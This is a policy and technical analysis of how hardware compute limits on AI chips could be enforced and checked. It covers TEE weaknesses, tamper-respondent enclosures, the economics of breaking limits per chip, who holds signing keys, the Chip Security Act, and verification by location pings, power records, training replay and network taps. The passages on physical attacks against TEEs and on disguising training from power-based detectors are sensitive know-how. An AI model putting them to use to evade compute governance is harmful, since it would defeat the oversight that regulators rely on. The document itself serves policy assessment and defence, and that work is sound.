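A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Cloud companies offer TEEs so that a hospital, for instance, can process patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company read them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs that protect whole virtual machines.

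Most TEEs on sale are meant to stop remote attackers, other customers on the same machine and the cloud company's own software. A compute limit must also withstand the hardware's owner, who has unsupervised access to the hardware and a reason to attack it. O'Gara and colleagues note that current TEEs are not physically secure enough for untrusted operators or for use without inspections.

The makers' own statements confirm this:

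| Maker | Position on physical attacks |
|---|---|
| AMD | Outside the scope of SEV-SNP |
| Intel | Outside the protection its server memory encryption offers, for the attacks reported in 2025 |
| Nvidia | "Basic" attacks are in scope and "sophisticated" ones are not |

In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers defeated Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments (TEEs). Their equipment cost under €50 in one case (KU Leuven) and under $1,000 in another (SecurityWeek). Both makers responded to the 2025 work by saying that their security guarantees don't cover such attacks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 work, which included forging attestation on Intel's platform.

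AMD planned no fix and said so in both its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, but recommended a setting on newer processors that helps against some of the attacks. It kept its position in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) and advises those relying on a platform to understand how it is physically protected.

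Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to guard against physical access. That complaint is fair for a customer who bought protection against a cloud company. For a regulator, though, the written exclusion of physical attacks is enough to show that the maker doesn't offer the guarantee a compute limit needs.

Nvidia's promise is broader, but its confidential mode also requires a processor with Intel's or AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE). SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's protection uses these TEEs as a trust anchor. A weakness in the main processor can therefore undermine the evidence about the AI chip, so an assessor has to read the exclusions for every component.

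Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP that a malicious cloud host could carry out in software. The attack had a 100% success rate and forged attestation. The regulator should therefore ask how quickly the maker repairs such flaws and whether owners must install the repair before they get another licence.

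TEEs are also limited in how many chips they can cover. Ansari writes that TEEs on AI chips don't yet work across several chips, but Nvidia's August 2025 document describes groups of up to eight. Chips of the H100 generation send data to each other unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell chips encrypt it. A training run on 1,000 chips would need 125 groups of eight, and the regulator would still have to combine their reports.

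### Enclosures that erase keys

A sealed enclosure can protect a chip against an owner who opens the server. Sensors or a fine wire mesh detect the intrusion, and the device erases a key it needs to start. O'Gara and colleagues call this "tamper-respondent" protection and note that some commercial security modules already use it.

AI chips are harder to enclose than those modules because they draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also can't open the enclosure for ordinary repairs. Chipmakers are starting to build some protection into the silicon. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is adding protection for the back of the chip.

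The sensors need power even when the server is off, or an owner could unplug the server before opening the enclosure. A battery can keep them running in storage and during shipping. Another design derives the key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so opening the enclosure changes the key. This protects the chip without a battery, and the sensors can resume monitoring when the power returns.

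False alarms would be expensive. If each chip's enclosure had one false alarm a century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about two a week. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $3 million a year. Erasing a key that the maker can replace would be cheaper, but the maker would need a safe way to restore it.

### What a break costs per chip

An owner gains from breaking a limit if the extra computing is worth more than the attack. For n chips, the comparison is roughly

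cost per chip = R / n + E + S + D

R is the cost of developing the attack. For each unlocked chip, E is the cost of equipment, S is the cost of staff, and D is the cost of chips destroyed in the process.

Suppose an owner wants to unlock 1,000 H100s that would otherwise stop working for lack of a licence. Running each chip for three more years at $2 per chip-hour would be worth about $53,000, ignoring electricity costs.

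*Ledger Donjon's Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how Ledger Donjon recovered a protected secret from a Raspberry Pi microcontroller with about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, after preparation that damaged the chip. Raspberry Pi had invited such tests and already revised the chip after earlier findings. The equipment needed to attack an H100 might cost more because the chip is far more complex.

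The table compares three hypothetical attacks. The cheap one costs $1 million to develop, then $1,000 in equipment and $1,000 in labour for each chip. The laboratory attacks cost $5 million to develop. Each attempt takes a laboratory one week and $10,000 in staff time. Half the attempts fail and destroy a $30,000 chip. Unlocking all 1,000 chips separately in a year of 50 working weeks takes 40 laboratories.

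| Cost per unlocked chip | Cheap attack on each chip | Laboratory attack on each chip | Laboratory attack that reveals a shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Equipment | $1,000 | $10,000 | $250 |
| Staff | $1,000 | $20,000 | $20 |
| Destroyed chips | – | $30,000 | $30 |
| Total | $3,000 | $65,000 | $5,300 |

If the computing is worth $53,000 per chip, the owner would lose money by attacking each chip in a laboratory. A shared key would make the attack profitable, because the owner could pay for one successful attack and use it on every chip. With 10,000 chips, the attack would cost about $530 per chip.

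The security blocks in Petrie's main design store only a public key, so they hold no secret for an attacker to extract. The attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip.

The result also depends on the price of computing. At $4 per chip-hour, each unlocked chip is worth about $105,000, and even the separate laboratory attacks are profitable. A company that can't lawfully rent chips might value one even more. A regulator should therefore base the calculation on what the computing is worth to the particular owner, rather than on the market rent.

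A failure of the limit can matter even if it affects relatively few chips. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but 1,000 unlocked H100s would take only a month to complete a training run that Scher and colleagues would ban.

### Commercial firms, well-funded groups and states

Whether a limit withstands the chip's owner also depends on which of Ansari's three kinds of adversary that owner is. A commercial firm trying to save licence fees will mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence checks, or disguise its work. Signed firmware and secure boot can stop much of this. Ansari adds, citing RAND, that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

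A well-funded group outside government can buy equipment for physical attacks but will probably use it selectively. Ansari doubts that Petrie's blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, have room for all the defences they would need against such a group. Petrie's main design doesn't store secret keys, so it doesn't need the defences that protect them, but the blocks would still need protection against attacks that make a circuit skip its check. Petrie addresses this by using thousands of blocks, so that disabling one achieves little.

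A state may have laboratories that can examine and edit individual circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. The more serious threat is a backdoor that someone adds during design or manufacturing, because it would spread to a whole production run.

Applied to the limits in earlier sections, this reasoning gives a rough guide:

| Limit | Commercial firm | Well-funded group | State |
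|---|---|---|---|
| Driver setting | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Licence in signed firmware, with old versions withdrawn | Probably holds | Doubtful | Probably fails |
| Thousands of security blocks | Probably holds | Disputed | Needs inspections |
| Meter in a sealed enclosure | Probably holds | May hold | Needs inspections |
| Speed limited by leaving out circuits | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Ansari notes that nobody has tested security blocks or sealed meters against physical attacks, so their ratings are predictions. Leaving circuits out of a chip still doesn't cap its owner's total computation.

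### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can tamper with it. Ansari considers tamper-evident hardware, which only has to show traces of interference, good enough against states. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites for signs of cheating but can't switch them off.

This standard requires inspectors who can reach the chips. They would compare serial numbers with a registry, check seals and enclosures, and cut open a sample of chips to look for altered circuits. If a share f of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors examine m chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

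1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose a company has tampered with 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. Examining 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, if the examination always detects tampering. If the company tampered with only 100, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance. Cutting open 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, so inspectors would want cheaper checks for most of them. They also have to draw the sample from all the chips the company owns, which they can't do if the company hides some.

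Inspections can deter even a cheap attack. In the earlier example, unlocking 1,000 chips for $3,000 each would gain the owner about $50 million. If discovery meant losing all 10,000 chips, worth $300 million, a 96% chance of being caught would make the expected loss far larger than the gain.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the enclosed guarantee processor, sets a much stricter standard. It requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without making the device permanently inoperable, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. The hardware would detect an intrusion and permanently disable itself. The memo suggests this could remove the need for human inspections, which states may not want in their data centres.

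The disagreement is partly about whether punishment can come in time. The memo argues that penalties after the fact may be useless if the violation leads to an AI catastrophe. An inspection six months after a banned training run can prove that someone cheated but can't undo the run. Ansari's standard works better when one violation is tolerable and the owner fears being caught. O'Gara and colleagues describe "openly adversarial" settings, in which attackers don't care about discovery. Against such an owner, tamper evidence warns other countries but doesn't enforce the limit.

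The stricter standard also carries risks. One fail-safe in the memo would make the device self-destruct if it lost all power, so a flat battery in a warehouse could ruin a chip that nobody had tampered with. The memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari's April 2026 review still reported that high physical security could take several years.

The memo's proposal also does not cover the security of the assembly chain, where an added backdoor could defeat the enclosure before the chip reaches its owner. Petrie's remedy is to audit the final design, then take apart and image a sample of the manufactured chips, so the hardware would need inspections at the factory even if it needed none in the data centre.

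## Deciding who holds the keys and what the law requires

Whoever holds the right signing key can change a chip's compute limit, even if the meter withstands every attack by the chip's owner. Suppose a company in Malaysia runs 1,000 of its own H100s, which need a new licence every week. The issuer, rather than the company, decides how much the chips can compute, because it can change the allowance at each renewal or stop the chips within a week by not signing a new licence.

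The issuer's licensing key signs the allowances, and the chipmaker's firmware key signs the program that checks them. The firmware key is more powerful, because its holder can release a version of the program with no licence check. If three governments must approve the Malaysian company's licences but Nvidia alone signs the firmware, Nvidia can still remove the limit, and a government with legal power over Nvidia could order it to.

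Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem because their circuits contain the public key used to check licences, so new firmware can't replace it. But if a thief stole the matching secret key, nobody could replace the public key in chips already sold.

### Choosing a signer

| Signer | If it refuses to sign | If it disappears | If a thief copies its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker | Chips stop when their licences run out, and the owner may be able to sue | Chips stop unless someone else has the keys | The thief can unlock chips, or disable them with new firmware |
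| One government | Chips stop, and a foreign owner has little recourse | Chips stop unless another agency takes over | The thief can unlock chips |
| Several governments | Chips keep working if enough of the others sign | The same | The thief needs several keys |

The chipmaker is the easiest choice to hold the keys, since Nvidia already signs the H100's firmware. It also wants to keep its customers satisfied, which reassures chip owners but should worry an enforcer. A chipmaker can also lose interest, as Intel apparently did with On Demand.

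A government has more reason to enforce the limit, but it could also withhold licences over an unrelated trade dispute. Its policy may not last as long as the chips. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 about 15 months after President Biden signed it, and a licensing office created by a similar order could close just as quickly.

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) asks who would do the verification, why anyone should trust them and how they would protect the information they collect. The paper suggests collecting very little, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and no training data.

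### Requiring several governments to agree

Several governments could each hold a key, and the chip would accept a licence only if enough of them had signed it. If any k of the n signatures are enough, the chips keep working when up to n − k governments refuse to sign, and a thief would need k keys to forge a licence.

As an example, assume that each signer has a 10% chance of failing to sign a renewal and a 5% chance of having lost its key to a thief:

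| Signatures needed | Chance that the chips get no licence | Chance that a thief can sign one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three signatures is better than relying on a single signer on both counts. The figures assume that signers fail independently, which is optimistic. Allies might jointly refuse to sign during a dispute, and if all the governments kept their keys in the same kind of device, one flaw could expose every key.

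Politics may also rule out the safer arrangements. If the signers were the United States, China and an American ally, and any two signatures were enough, the United States and its ally could cut off China's chips or raise the limit for their own companies, so China would presumably want a veto. But if every signer has a veto, each can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

As a compromise, the chip could accept a single signature for a routine renewal and require all three for an increase. It would then have to reject a second routine licence in the same week, or a government could sign as many as its companies wanted. That requires a clock that the owner can't change. The governments would also have to approve firmware jointly, for the reason given above.

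Setting up such a system could take years. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute entered into force eleven years after the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946. They also expect countries that are building their own AI industries to be reluctant. France's AI Commission had already complained that Biden's order would reinforce American dominance.

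### The case for limits in hardware

Advocates mostly compare a limited chip with no chip at all. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the weaknesses of export controls. Officials cannot reliably find out who has a chip once it has left the country, so the rules restrict honest buyers too. A smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China afterwards.

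CNAS also argues that ordinary controls have to keep expanding as algorithms improve. A chip with a built-in limit would let the government restrict large-scale training while still allowing other uses. In October 2023, BIS, the export-control agency, invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models and said it might exempt such chips from some controls. In a RAND report, Kulp and colleagues explored designs that might qualify.

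Usage licences have a further attraction for CNAS, which is that they give owners a reason to install security updates.

FlexHEG's designers argue that governments which don't trust one another might accept its guarantee processor more readily than foreign inspectors, because the processor could check a rule without revealing the owner's code or data.

These advocates don't claim that the technology is ready. CNAS wanted country-level location checks soon but more research before any higher-stakes use.

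### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia rejected built-in shutdown controls in August 2025. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and lists uses that a shutdown could disrupt, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip as a warning, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The Clipper chip was a US encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read private data.

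CNAS also treats the Clipper chip as an example to avoid, and replies that a good design needs no secret access. In its post, Nvidia objects to controls that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. A usage licence could be written into the sales contract, with its design open to inspection. A rule could also cover only data-centre chips, so that it would not affect the scanners.

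That reply addresses secrecy but not dependence on the signer. A buyer can fully understand a weekly licence and still lose the use of a data centre if the issuer stops signing. Part of the danger exists already, since anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware key might be able to load harmful firmware onto today's chips. A licence requirement adds the risk that chips would stop working if the issuer went out of business or lost its key.

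*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the Chinese cyber regulator had questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said US AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, and it demanded documents from the company. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed.

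Outsiders can't easily verify a denial, particularly when researchers have had to piece together how Nvidia's protections work. The episode suggests that talk of such controls can damage trust before anyone builds them. An open design would help, but a Chinese buyer would still have good reason to object if the US government alone held the keys.

### Feasibility and lost customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill to help detect smuggled AI chips. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) calls the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips.

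Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since given a different account of Nvidia's view. He said Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a November interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

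Nvidia's products make the account more plausible. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional software that uses the chips' confidential-computing features to indicate which country they are in. Foster had earlier told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. But all of this concerns location, so Foster's account is not evidence that Nvidia considers a tamper-resistant compute meter feasible.

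*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that companies tracking shipments of sensitive technology also support the bill, though they might gain business from it. Other trade groups want more testing first. In a joint letter, CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, and several other associations urged lawmakers to evaluate the methods with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before requiring anything.

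The commercial objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that tracking would raise doubts about the reliability of American AI technology, and recommends giving BIS more money and staff instead. CNAS answers that broad export controls also push foreign companies to remove American suppliers, so a targeted mechanism could reduce that pressure.

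The objection is weak for a buyer who would otherwise get no advanced chip, but stronger for a company in India or Brazil that can buy one without a limit today. If that company switches to a maker whose chips have no meter, the United States loses the sale and cannot enforce the limit.

### How a location check works

In the "ping" check that CNAS describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip can sign the reply with its own key so that another machine can't answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t and c is the speed of light,

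distance ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make a smuggled chip seem closer, the owner would have to extract its key and put it in a machine near the server. A slow network could also leave a legitimate chip unconfirmed, because a reply that takes 20 milliseconds gives a limit of 3,000 kilometres, which includes part of southern China.

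Repeated checks might have detected that the 2,400 chips had left Malaysia after the inspection. But a ping doesn't show how many operations a chip has performed or for whom. A chip in Singapore would pass while a Chinese company used it over the internet, the kind of use the November rule on remote access addresses.

### The Chip Security Act

As of 8 December 2026, no US law requires AI chips to verify their location or limit their computation. Export rules control who may buy fast chips and how much capacity data centres may provide to certain foreign customers.

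Congress may soon add a tracking requirement through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by July the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills due to enter the Senate's version. Beijing denounced the three bills that month, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three.

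The newest version of the defence bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), is dated 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote that same week and that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. It also cites a former White House official who expects the bill to ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

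In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered an earlier draft of the Act as an addition to the House bill. That draft, which may differ from the December wording, would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to reveal whether a chip had been illegally diverted to China or another restricted destination.

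The June text of the Act would let Commerce choose on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, pings, or another method that gives significant confidence. Supporters sometimes describe the Act more narrowly. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, for example, describes it as a requirement for location verification.

None of these options limits computation. The draft Act contains no ceiling in FLOP or chip-hours, no counter of work done and no mechanism for stopping a chip. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area). Commerce may still be able to require one, because the draft doesn't expressly forbid such a mechanism and preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

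| Step in the June text | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days after enactment |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment |
| Final rule and basic mechanisms | 1 year after enactment |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment |
| Any requirement to use the stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not be required until the end of 2030. The assessment would have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale, which an enforcer needs to know before relying on any hardware limit.

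In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that a year is too long to wait for the basic mechanisms. The May 2025 version of the bill required them within 180 days. Rehman also wants inspections to be random, since "periodic" ones may give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

Rehman's quotations from the March committee version show that the June draft was weaker in at least two places. The March version required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, but the June draft says only that the rule "may" do so. The March version also required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June draft ties verification to Commerce's recommendations. Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if they burdened American competitiveness too much and foreign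 chips were plentiful. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. Newsroom America reports that it would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, and that someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would control access, but it would cap total computation only if each licence also stated how much computation it allowed.

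### Chips already sold

A new design doesn't change the chips that companies already own. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s without meters can perform 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. Even if 5% of the remaining chips failed every year, about 15,500 would still work after five years, and they could do the same work in 19 days.

Huizenga's draft would not apply to chips in the United States. It appears to cover older chips abroad only if someone transfers them after the rule takes effect. The draft doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks, so a software check could in principle work on older chips. But an owner who had smuggled the chips probably wouldn't install it. Auditors could count older chips without new software if they knew where the chips were.

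Limits on what models can do would cover both old and new chips. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits on 30 November 2026, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the suggested metric. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Chips and billing meters don't measure perplexity, so someone would have to test each model on a chosen set of texts.

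## Checking from outside how much was computed

An enforcer can also let the operator run its chips without a gate, measure from outside how much they computed, and punish any excess. This works on chips that have no meter, including those already sold. The enforcer can own the measuring equipment, such as a power meter clamped to a supply cable, so that the operator can't use root access to control it.

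Suppose a company declares a site with 1,000 chips and says it used them for one training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It could break a limit by doing extra work at that site or by running a second, undeclared site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses "correctness" for whether declared chips did only the declared work, and "completeness" for whether the enforcer knows about every chip. Even a perfect meter at the declared site would not help establish completeness.

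*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, recordings of network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

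### What a power record can exclude

Every operation uses energy, so the energy a site draws limits how much it could have computed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how tight that limit is on Nvidia's A100.

One energy reading is compatible with very different amounts of computation, because operations don't all use the same amount of energy. When the researchers ran matrix multiplications on one A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. Idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts.

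They summarise the uncertainty in a number called β, the largest hidden computation that a power record can't exclude, as a share of the most the machine could do in that time in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two quantities:

β = min[ s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The expression s × h + b is the energy the verifier can't account for, converted into operations. In it, s reflects uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses, and b reflects uncertainty about idle power. The expression (1 − h) × γ is the remaining capacity, where γ allows for a faster number format.

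If the verifier has only the power record and confirmation of the declared work and its number format, the A100 measurements give s ≈ 2.1, b ≈ 0.26 and γ = 2. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the machine and β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the declaration.

To find out how much of this room a real program could use, the researchers compared pairs of runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair drew the same total energy, but one did only the declared work and the other did extra work as well. The extra work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure may be too pessimistic, since it combines the least favourable value of every unknown, and perhaps no single program could produce them all at once.

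### Why re-running the declared work helps

A verifier with only a power record has to accept any energy total that the declared work could plausibly have needed. For 16-bit work on the A100, that ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the declared work actually needed an amount near the bottom of the range, the operator could have used the rest of the energy for other work. The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own chips to measure how much energy it needs. The only energy left unexplained is then the difference between what its chips and the operator's chips use for the same work.

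Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the conditions above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The power record and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers in the study | 0.071 |
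| The chip was busy throughout, which narrows the range of its idle power | 0.059 |

β drops to 0.34 only if the operator's clock speed is known, and no method of checking that from outside is ready to use. Otherwise, β stays at about 1 even after re-running. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the two sets of chips differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. The A100s in the study were at least that similar, but a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which the researchers use for chips from different makers, would raise β to about 0.54. The last two rows add assumptions about what the operator is doing that can't be confirmed from a power record.

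A site with 1,000 A100s has a peak of 3.12 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so its capacity over 30 days is about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the results for one chip held for the whole site, the hidden work could be:

| β | Hidden work in 30 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 32 days |
| 0.41 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 90 days |
| 0.059 | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 21 months |

At 40% utilisation, the same site would do about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP of ordinary work in a month, so even with a β of 0.41 it could hide as much work as it would normally do in total. A power meter alone could not enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP here, though it could help a lot if the verifier met the strictest conditions.

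The figures may not carry over to a whole site. The researchers read energy from the chip's own counter, whereas an outside meter would also include cooling and power-conversion losses, which adds uncertainty. They don't offer a formula for many chips working together, because the operator chooses how to spread the work among them. Nobody has measured β for the H100, which is about three times as fast.

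### Recognising training by its rhythm

Power records are better at showing what kind of work a site is doing. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in step. In a companion study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts.

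On simulated power records, the detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, needing only two meter readings a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective one escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small training experiments, an operator using this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

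A regulator could use such a detector at a site whose operator claims it only runs finished models. But the detector doesn't count FLOP, and other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off. It still needs to be tested at a real data centre.

### Replaying a training run

The power bounds assume that the declared work really took place. To check that, a verifier can repeat parts of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design:

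1. At random moments, a chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the part of the AI model in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the operator supplies the matching transcript, and the verifier re-runs parts of it to see whether they lead to the recorded result.

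The transcript gives the model's size and the number of training tokens, so the verifier can calculate the FLOP without guessing the utilisation rate. Unlike a counter in the chip, the transcript can also show which work was training and which was, for example, a safety test.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, if each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP by a company with 100,000 H100s, they would have to examine 771 chips a year. For a run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, they would have to examine 24,300. The calculation covers runs that use at least twice the permitted computation. A snapshot is evidence of a violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit, so an operator who stopped just above the limit would probably not be caught.

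The design still relies on the chip, since only signed firmware can guarantee the snapshots. Checking is also harder because repeating a calculation on different chips rarely gives exactly the same result. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits. A verifier who accepts approximate matches leaves some room for false records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests for such records. The tests caught all the attacks known from earlier research on proving that training took place.

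Later work has achieved exact replay. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on about 400 billion tokens, fixing the order of every calculation. They published the data and a copy of the model saved every 100 training steps. Anyone can repeat any of the roughly 81,000 steps, even on a different make of processor, and check that the result matches to the last bit.

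By the usual formula, the run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, far less than the runs that treaties would restrict. Ordinary optimised software would have been about five times as fast on the 48 H100s that Donaghy and colleagues used. With the same slowdown, a training run that normally takes a month would take five, and few developers would accept this without a legal requirement.

Exact replay may become possible without slowing down the developer's original run. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of training with standard floating-point arithmetic, but only where the verifier's hardware and software match the developer's.

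The verifier can check a run by repeating only part of it. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to hashes of all the intermediate results before a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. As with inspecting chips for tampering, if 1% of the segments are false, a few hundred random checks will probably expose one. But even a perfect replay proves only that the declared run took place. To learn whether the chips did anything else, the verifier needs snapshots from them, a power record or a recording of their traffic.

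### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest placing taps between AI chips and comparing the traffic with the declared work. That would give a detailed picture of a training run, but they list both the taps and the method of analysis as unsolved problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates monitoring the traffic inside a server as medium in feasibility and available within a year, but adds that training and the use of finished models may produce traffic too similar to tell apart.

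*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a device that taps every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that enters or leaves and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the computation behind it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

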